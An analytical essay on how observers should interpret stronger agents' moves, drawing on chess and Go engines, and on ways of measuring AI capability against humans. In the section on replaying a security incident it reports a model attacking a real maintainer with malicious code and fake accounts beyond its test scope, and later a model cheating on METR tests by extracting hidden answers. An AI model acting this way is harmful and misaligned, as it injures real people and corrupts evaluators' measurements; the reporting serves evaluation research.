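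Someone could be very good at predicting a grandmaster's moves and still play much worse than the grandmaster. A person who correctly predicted 97% of the moves would miss about one in a 40-move game, and one bad move can lose the game.

Anyone with a copy of a chess engine can find out what it would play, if the settings are the same and the engine doesn't use randomness. The principle therefore excludes help from machines. One reader of Arbital's article objects that a person could in principle do all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper, so Deep Blue is only faster than us, not better. The reader grants that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Calculating that slowly wouldn't help in a game with a clock.

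*Relative Abstracted Agency* describes a range of methods for predicting an agent, suited to different gaps in capability between the agent and the observer. An amateur watching Stockfish predicts best by considering only its goal. A player closer to its level can ask what a good player would do in its place. An observer who knows the agent's particular weaknesses can also take those into account, as Kasparov did when he gave up material to steer Deep Blue into positions it played poorly. An observer with enough information and computing power can simulate the agent exactly, without considering its goals.

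### Proofs that prediction is impossible

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a short proof that people can't predict a superintelligence. A person who could accurately predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. This is Vinge's argument, and it has the same limits. It rules out only predicting every decision precisely and consistently, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than random guessing.

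He also suggests measuring unpredictability by how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, with the surprise roughly proportional to the gap in intelligence. Yudkowsky's examples count against this rule of thumb, because once an observer's move forecasts are the same for a grandmaster and a world champion, a bigger gap needn't make the moves more surprising.

Yampolskiy concludes that perfectly safe AI is impossible but that safer AI is possible, because some things about such systems remain predictable. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light and that competing superintelligences would respond to economic incentives. These are forecasts of results, and they depend on knowing something about the agents' goals.

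Alfonseca and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Someone could write a program that does harm only if another computation finishes, so deciding whether the program is harmful would require deciding whether that computation finishes, which no procedure can do in general. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the same reasoning shows no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a calculator. Engineers still make reliable calculators, because they only need to check the program they have built.

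They then add their own argument, that an intelligent system can't know for certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If someone had a simple method for predicting whether its decisions would be safe, the system could use that method on itself and know the answer in advance, so they conclude that no such method can exist. The argument is weak because it demands certainty about every decision. A grandmaster can be practically certain, before looking at a position, of not giving away a queen for nothing, and a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of a result doesn't need certainty.

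### Simulating the other player

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) model games in which one player can pay a fee to run a copy of the other, learn exactly what the other is about to do, and then choose the best response. The simulating player doesn't have to be the more capable one.

Their main example is about trust. Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI system from a company called Bobble invest it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split equally. If Bobble has told it to cheat, it takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to be cheated and declines, so neither gains anything.

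Now suppose Bobble shares the AI's code and Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate it. This creates a new equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking. When she simulates, she gains $25,000 in 93% of cases and always pays the $7,000 fee, so she averages $16,250. She averages the same when she trusts Bobble, because a 7% risk of losing $100,000 also costs her $7,000 on average. Bobble averages $25,000 whether it cooperates or cheats, since cheating succeeds only one time in six.

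In this equilibrium, Alice would check just as often if checking became cheaper. If the fee fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five times out of six, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when distrust of one player is the only obstacle to cooperation, letting the other player simulate them makes a better outcome possible for both, as long as simulation takes little enough from the simulator's payoff. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. Suppose two players each choose a number from 1 to 10, and the simulator wins a dollar if the numbers match and loses one otherwise. If both choose at random, the simulator loses 80 cents per round on average. If simulation is free, the simulator wins a dollar every time. KataGo's adversary had a similar advantage, because it could consult a copy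 of KataGo's network.

Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another of their examples, two people could start a profitable business and keep the proceeds behind a password that one of them chooses. If the other can easily simulate that choice, the password offers no protection, so they never start the business.

These results assume that the simulation is perfectly accurate and that the simulated agent can't tell it from the real situation, which may become harder to arrange as AI systems grow more capable. Bobble could also hand over the wrong code, or change it afterwards. The model also assumes that the simulator can foresee even random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) covers the case where it can't. In the number game, a simulation would then reveal only that the opponent picks each number 10% of the time, which the simulator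 could have guessed without simulating.

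## How to interpret a stronger agent's surprising move

An observer can be sure that a stronger agent will win while being unsure how (Vingean uncertainty), so some of the agent's moves will look like mistakes. Suppose a chess engine retreats a well-placed knight for no reason that an amateur can see. The amateur may have missed a reason for the move, such as a threat that only the retreat prevents, or the engine may have erred. The engine may also have a different goal from the one the amateur assumes, perhaps because its operator set it to play for a draw. Or it may be exploiting its opponent, as the engine Leela does in odds games when it makes moves that a perfect player would punish but a human probably won't.

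The right response to a surprising move depends on why the agent made it. If the move is a real error, an opponent should exploit it at once, but doing so is dangerous if the apparent error is a trap. If the agent has a different goal from the one assumed, every forecast based on that assumption needs revising, including the forecast that the agent will win.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

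Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* argues that an observer surprised by a stronger agent's move should assume they missed something. The argument starts from efficiency, which means that the observer can't expect to improve on the agent's choices. It then extends the idea to the agent's estimates, whose errors the observer can't systematically predict.

A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains. But we shouldn't expect to know that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could use the same reasoning to correct it.

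An efficient agent can still be wrong. Arbital compares such an agent to the short-term prices of heavily traded shares, which are sometimes badly wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict in which direction.

Suppose an observer expects an efficient agent to choose X, then notices that Y would serve the agent's goal better. The observer should stop expecting X. If the agent chooses X anyway, X is probably better than it looks, or Y is worse. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates this with chess engines from different years. An engine from 1985 might lose to a fairly strong amateur, who might also notice that it moved its queen more often than winning required. By 2015, an amateur without a computer's help could no longer detect any such habit, and could explain a move only by saying that it probably led to a win.

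Whether the rule applies depends on the observer. Arbital applies it to ordinary players but not to grandmasters with hours to think. It says that no known agent is efficient relative to all humans outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. It also denies that corporations are efficient, since a company's share price often jumps when the company abandons a mistake that many investors had recognised for years. One reader guesses that when a Google Maps route seems stupid, there is a 40% chance that it really is.

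An agent can be better than us at a task and still be worse than us at predicting some of its own errors. KataGo plays Go far better than any amateur, but an amateur who has learned the ring attack can foresee a mistake that KataGo can't. Another reader argues that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything, because it could predict and correct any error that people could predict. This assumes that an agent that is better than us at a task is also better at predicting its own errors. For agents that exist today, we therefore need evidence of efficiency as well as evidence of strength.

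The rule also depends on a correct assumption about the agent's goal. If a move looks bad for winning the game, efficiency implies that the move is better than it looks only if the agent is trying to win.

### How often a suspicious move is an error

We can calculate how much weight an observer should give a suspicion that a move is wrong from three numbers: how often the agent errs, how often its errors look wrong to the observer, and how often its good moves do. Suppose a much stronger agent errs on 1% of its moves. Half of these errors look wrong to the observer, but so do 20% of its good moves. A peer, an agent about as strong as the observer, errs on 15% of its moves. Half of these errors also look wrong, but only 5% of the peer's good moves do, because the observer understands them better.

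| Out of 1,000 moves | Much stronger agent | Peer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 150 |
| Errors that look wrong | 5 | 75 |
| Good moves that look wrong | 198 | 43 |
| Chance that a suspicious move is an error | 2.5% | 64% |

The rates are invented, but they show two ways a skill gap makes the observer's suspicions less reliable. If the stronger agent erred less often but the observer understood its good moves as well as a peer's, a suspicious move would be an error 9% of the time. If the agent erred as often as a peer but its good moves were harder to understand, a suspicious move would be an error 31% of the time. The two effects together lower the rate to 2.5%.

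Over a 40-move game, this observer would suspect that about eight of the stronger agent's moves were errors, and would be right once every five games. Moves that look fine to the observer are errors about 0.6% of the time. A suspicious move is four times as likely to be an error, so it may still deserve a second look.

A better observer should defer less. If a grandmaster watching the same agent spotted 70% of its errors and wrongly suspected only 1% of its good moves, a move the grandmaster suspected would be an error 41% of the time.

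### AlphaGo's surprises

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, by four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game astonished the commentators and Lee. Google put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes AlphaGo's play in the match as apparently violating long-standing Go traditions. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to regard the move as brilliant, so the people who thought it looked wrong had missed something.

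The 1 in 10,000 figure measures how unlike human play the move was, not how good it was. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had the same estimated chance of being played, and AlphaGo failed to anticipate it. According to Demis Hassabis, who led the AlphaGo team, the program made a mistake on move 79, but its network still estimated its chance of winning at around 70% (WFAE, 2016). The estimate fell sharply only at move 87, and AlphaGo eventually resigned.

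Inverse cites a report from the venue that some of AlphaGo's moves in the fourth game looked more like mistakes than strategies. They probably were mistakes, but Hassabis said just after the game that his team wasn't yet sure what had happened. Anyone who had concluded from move 37 that all of AlphaGo's strange moves were brilliant would have misread this game. AlphaGo's confidence at move 79 wouldn't have corrected them, because it came from the same network that had misjudged the position.

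An early AlphaGo move in the fifth game was more ambiguous. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that it looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new idea. AlphaGo won after 280 moves in a game that was close until the end. The win doesn't settle whether the move was a mistake, because a strong player can make an error and still win.

A move may be inferior even if no human can find fault with it. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. He said that computers had shown humans to be completely wrong about Go. A few months later, a new version called AlphaGo Zero defeated Ke Jie's opponent 89 games to 11, a gap of about 360 Elo points. The version that beat Ke Jie must have been making many errors that only a stronger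 program could exploit.

### Winning by half a point

When AlphaGo was ahead, it often made moves that looked lazy, giving up points that a human professional would have kept. Go players call such moves slack.

The move is surprising because the agent's goal differs from the one the observer assumes. According to the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, AlphaGo's neural networks estimate its probability of winning. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Suppose one move wins 90% of the time, usually by about 20 points, and another wins 95% of the time, usually by half a point. A program that maximises its chance of winning will choose the second. An observer who assumes it is maximising its margin will think it has needlessly given up about 20 points.

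This misreading can also make a forecast wrong. An observer who sees the program's lead shrink from ten points to one may think the opponent is catching up, when the program has become more certain to win. The mistake is easy to correct in AlphaGo's case because its designers chose what it maximises.

### Deep Blue's last-second switch

Near the end of the first game of its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, Deep Blue was clearly losing. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that it had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched to a completely different one at the last second. Deep Blue resigned a move later.

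Andy Boyd of the University of Houston reports that the designers later blamed the switch on a bug. But the writer Nate Silver argues that Kasparov took the strange move as a sign of superior intelligence, which badly shook his confidence. Kasparov never beat Deep Blue again, losing two of the remaining five games and drawing three. Boyd accepts that the move affected Kasparov but says nobody will ever fully understand its effect on his play.

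If Silver is right, Kasparov deferred too much to Deep Blue. The two were close to equal in strength, so the figures for a peer in the calculation above fit better than those for a much stronger agent. A move that looked wrong to the world champion was more likely to be an error than a deep idea. The move also had a simpler explanation, since a program has little to guide its choice when every move loses.

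Kasparov made a different misjudgment in the second game. Deep Blue built up a positional advantage and then denied him any counterplay. He found this so sophisticated that he accused IBM of cheating, and he kept up the accusation for nearly 20 years. He had wrongly taken good moves as evidence that a person was choosing them. Observers of online games and of AI systems with human operators also have to judge whether a person or a machine chose a move, and studying the moves alone may not be enough.

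### Whether experts can learn from the moves

If an observer missed the reason for a move, learning it might help them understand the next one. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself.

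The researchers looked for concepts, which they defined as patterns in AlphaZero's neural network that separated the line of play it chose from the lines it rejected. They kept a concept only if positions that illustrated it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero learn to choose the same moves. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because these fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's own.

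Each grandmaster first tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions, then saw its preferred lines for those positions without any explanation in words, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before seeing its lines and in 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while another barely improved, from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, worse on two and the same on three.

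In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a more advanced square, where a pawn could attack it, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasted move drew the pawn forward, which exposed Black's king and made it possible for White to sacrifice the queen later for a knight and a bishop. White is better after that sacrifice, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster could explain part of the idea after seeing AlphaZero's lines.

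The study was small and had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The second set may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles but chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players favored familiar strategies. Even so, the results suggest that once the best human players see what follows, they can understand some of the moves that surprised them.

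There is much more evidence from Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. Move quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of other superhuman programs.

Professionals also began trying new moves earlier in their games, and the new moves got better. Before 2016, a move that took a game into a sequence nobody had played before scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards the difference was 0.09 points. The novelty of a professional's move, which used to be a modest sign that the move was worse, is now almost no sign of that.

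Shin and colleagues found evidence that the players had done more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. So did moves played just after an opponent had left KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of openings were new by move 21.

A comparison over time can't by itself prove that the programs caused the improvement, and because KataGo grades the moves, players score higher when they agree with it. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes the doubt about causation less serious. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also cites a finding that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

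### Replaying a security incident

The chess and Go cases leave little doubt about what the program was trying to do. Researchers had much more trouble working this out in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. After failing at first, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project on the internet and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of the 43 test runs.

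In its written reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it might have made an honest mistake. Or it might have been so strongly disposed to complete the task that it would have attacked them even if it had believed they were real.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried to distinguish between these explanations by replaying the incident with different facts. To the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 had before the attack, they added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

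With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it attacked in every replay even with 16. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. A mistake about the facts therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The model's arguments were also one-sided. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. Mythos 5 made invalid arguments like this more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete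 assigned tasks, but they had no access to the training details that might confirm it.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

A replay is less informative if the agent suspects that it is one. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. It considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended, in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models almost never attacked, but they suspected such a test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the drop in attacks comes from better alignment and how much comes from the models being better at recognising tests.

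### Tests an observer can apply

Evidence about an agent's goal builds up over many moves. Suppose an observer is 98% sure that an agent is trying to win. If it is, 20% of its moves will look wrong to the observer, and if it has some other goal, 60% will. A single move that looks wrong raises the chance of another goal only from 2% to about 6%, but if 12 out of 20 moves look wrong, that chance rises to about 98%. This assumes that each move is independent evidence, which won't be true if the observer has misunderstood one long plan and finds every step suspicious.

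Game results can help distinguish an error from a hidden strength. If an agent scores 90% in games without an odd-looking move and 80% in games with it, about a hundred games of each kind make the difference fairly clear. That still doesn't prove the move is bad, because the agent may use it mainly in positions that are already poor, which is why Leela's tricks would fail this test.

An amateur who prefers a different move can also play it against the engine and see whether the engine has a strong answer. A second engine can evaluate the original move too. Suppose it flags 90% of the first engine's errors and only 2% of its good moves. If it flags the move the amateur suspects, the chance that the move is an error rises from 2.5% to 53%. This calculation assumes that the second engine evaluates moves independently of both the amateur and the first engine. Several leading Go engines shared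 the ring flaw, so agreement between them would have been misleading.

Mathematics allows a stronger check. If an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, a computer can verify every step. A mathematician can then accept the theorem before understanding why the proof takes a strange route, as long as someone has confirmed that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

An observer can distinguish between the explanations by replaying the position and changing one thing at a time. If an engine chose a move to exploit its opponent, it should choose differently when set to expect perfect replies. If it erred because it had too little time, a longer search may change its choice. If the move stays the same in both cases, the observer has more reason to suspect that they have missed something or are wrong about the goal. However, even a very long search can fail to correct a blind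 spot like KataGo's.

A known weak spot can justify overruling even a much stronger agent. The 1% error rate in the earlier calculation is an average over all positions, and KataGo's error rate is far higher when an opponent is surrounding one of its ring-shaped groups. Suppose an observer knows that an agent errs on 60% of its moves in one kind of position. If half of those errors and 20% of the good moves look wrong, as before, then a move that looks wrong in such a position is an error about 79% of the time.

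## How AI systems are measured against humans

How much an observer should defer to an AI system depends on how much better it is than people. AI systems are usually compared with people by percentile, the share of people they outperform, but a percentile can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. Two chess engines rated 2900 and 3549 would both outperform 100% of humans, but by the Elo formula the second would score almost 98% of the points against the first.

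### Levels based on percentiles

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems into levels by comparing them with people. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper grades breadth separately, so it classes Stockfish as superhuman but narrow. It defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms everyone at a wide range of tasks.

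These levels are easy to apply because they require only a ranking, not a unit of skill. But the top level has no upper limit, so it includes both of the engines above. The result also depends on which people are in the ranking. A chess player rated 2550 is far above the 99th percentile of people who play chess but is ordinary among grandmasters.

### Averaging over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoid the human ceiling by leaving humans out of the definition. They imagine putting an agent in every environment a computer program could produce, where an environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. The agent's intelligence is the sum, over all environments, of

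2^(−K) × V

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A person and a machine would each get a score, and nothing prevents the machine's from being higher than any person's.

Nobody can calculate these scores, because no procedure can find the shortest program in every case. The program's length also depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which agent scores higher. The weights also heavily favour simple environments: one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Surgery or diplomacy would take an enormous number of bits to describe, so even a huge advantage at either would hardly affect the total. The definition shows that intelligence beyond the human range is a coherent idea,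 but it gives forecasters no usable numbers.

### One scale fitted to many tests

Developers mostly compare AI systems on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or tasks. Any one benchmark is informative only for a while, because early systems all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks into a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

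1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. This is essentially Elo's formula with a benchmark as the opponent. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models and tests, much as players are linked through shared opponents. (The method belongs to item response theory, which designers of school exams use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions together.)

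Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) has a capability of 1.60 and its GPT-5 (2025) has a capability of 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, but 4% and 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and an α of 3.

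The research group Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). These values are arbitrary, so GPT-5 isn't 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any useful sense. Comparisons between gaps are more meaningful, because a gap twice as large as another stays twice as large however the scale is shifted or stretched.

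The index is therefore suited to measuring how fast models improve. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that Epoch estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024, and that OpenAI, using its own version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Anthropic also has its own version. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (margin of error 1.5 to 2.8).

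The scale contains only models and benchmarks, so it can't show how far any model is above or below people. Human test scores could in principle be added as if they came from another model, but few people have taken several of these benchmarks, and nobody is an expert in all the subjects they cover.

Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. Anthropic's models scored higher than the formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Two models with the same index can therefore be good at different things.

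### How long a task the system can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares them with people using the time people take to complete the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors first attempt a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the average time of their successful attempts. An AI system then tries each task about six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the system's success rate to task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

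A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long the AI works. A system with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person at tasks that take the person two hours. Its success rate on these tasks averages about half but varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

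Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026). These figures fit Epoch's scale fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon grows by a factor of about 40 with each unit of capability on their original scale, and their formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of almost exactly three hours.

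By 2026, the best models were completing so many of the longest tasks that METR could no longer tell how long a task they could handle. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. The longest tasks also have the weakest human data. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, 31 were at least eight hours long, but only five of those lengths came from timing people, and the other 26 were estimates.

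Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting bugs in the tests more often than any other public model tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a reliable measure of what the model can do.

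*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the figures depend on METR's choices. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% under every alternative tested. The horizons themselves changed more. If METR's contractors were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

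Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. In METR's data, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Elo ratings have a similar problem, since the size of a rating point varies along the scale.

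### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark the answers. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this makes the results nearly worthless for judging whether AI can replace workers, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work, and compares its contractors to new employees who don't yet know the project. The contractors have about five years of experience on average, so a horizon compares an AI system with a competent newcomer rather than with the best human.

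Companies have recently begun to publish AI systems' success rates on their own employees' tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI systems reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 to 41 times as long. Part of the difference is that the companies' researchers know their own projects and would do the same work much faster than METR's contractors. Naam cites estimates that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

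Time horizons also don't fully solve the problem with percentiles. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that a system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. The horizon would be infinite whether the system was slightly or vastly better, so it couldn't show the size of the gap either.

### Twice the human gap

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defines a superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, describes it more loosely in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* as much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

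The blogger thezvi uses a less demanding definition in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applying "superintelligence" to a system that can fully automate AI research, or to one that can do all digital work. The AI Futures Project ranks both below superintelligence. Two forecasters who disagree about when superintelligence will arrive may therefore be forecasting different things.

We can work out what the definition would require in chess. Suppose the median professional is rated 2500 and the best human 2853, a rating Magnus Carlsen has held. The gap is 353 points. Twice that is 706, so the line is at 2853 + 706 = 3559. titotal's figure for Stockfish 14 was 3549, ten points short. (Stockfish wouldn't be a superintelligence even above the line, because it can only play chess.)

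A ten-point difference means little because human and engine ratings are so weakly linked, and reasonable changes to the calculation move the line by much more than ten points.

| Version of the calculation | Line | Is 3549 above it? |
|---|---|---|
| Professional 2500, best human 2853 | 3559 | No |
| Best human 2800 | 3400 | Yes |
| Professional 2400 | 3759 | No |
| Professional 2000 | 4559 | No |
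| "2x greater" read as three times the gap | 3912 | No |
| AI twice as far above the professional as the best human is | 3206 | Yes |
| Gaps measured in Bradley–Terry strength | 3028 | Yes |

The definition of a professional matters a great deal, because the line rises two points for each point taken off the professional's rating. The AI Futures Project means the median if everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance exam, had trained professionally for the task, not the median of people who actually work in the field. Most of those test-takers would never become grandmasters, so 2000 may be closer to the intended median than 2500. If so, the line is about 1,000 points above Stockfish 14.

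The best human's rating matters even more, because each one-point change in it moves the threshold by three points. Carlsen's rating has fallen to a little above 2800, which lowers the threshold by about 150 points even if no engine improves.

The phrase "2x greater" is ambiguous in ordinary English, but the group's notes define it with a formula in which the gap between the AI and the best human equals twice the gap between the best human and the median.

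The choice of scale is harder to settle, because Elo ratings and Bradley–Terry strengths predict the same results in every game but put the line in different places. Bradley–Terry strength grows tenfold with every 400 Elo points, so if the professional's strength is 1, the best human's is 7.6, and the gap is 6.6. The line is then at 7.6 + 13.3 = 20.9, which corresponds to an Elo rating of only 3028. An engine rated 3300 is therefore above the line on the Bradley–Terry scale but below it on the Elo scale.

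On some scales, no score can meet the threshold for superintelligence. Suppose the median chess professional loses 0.20 pawns per move and the best human loses 0.12. A superintelligence would have to lose 0.16 less than the best human, or −0.04 pawns per move, which is impossible because perfect play loses zero.

The AI Futures Project measures capability gaps in standard deviations. Its forecasters imagine an unlimited number of people produced by the same process as the human experts, as if on parallel Earths, and ask how rare someone as good as the AI would be. They convert that rarity into standard deviations using a bell curve. This works for any task in which agents can be ranked, whatever units the results come in.

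The drawback is that no such people exist. If the best player is one in 2,000 professionals, that player is 3.3 standard deviations above the median, and the line is at 9.9. About one person in 4 × 10^22 would be that good. To turn this into a chess rating, we have to guess how ratings are distributed far beyond anyone who has ever lived. If they follow a bell curve, the line is still 3559. If instead every tenfold increase in rarity adds the same number of rating points, it's about 5100. We can't determine from data on real players which is right at that distance.

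The definition of "superintelligent" gives a clear answer only when the gap in ability is far above or far below its threshold. Stockfish 14 is far better at chess than any human, but whether it counts as "superintelligent" at chess depends on choices unrelated to how it plays.

### What AI could do in late 2026

On any scale, AI systems in late 2026 are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others. In mathematics, they have solved problems that no person had been able to solve. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and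 Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of the same result without an outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

These results show that AI can exceed the best human efforts on a particular problem, but the conditions were not equal. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they did about 100 years of continuous work, which mathematicians can do as a group but not individually. The comparison also depends on the goal. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that mathematicians really want understanding.

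Hacking skill has also risen abruptly. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost for the newer model was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Going from no successes to success in every completed run shows that the models improved, but not by how much or how they compare with the best human hackers.

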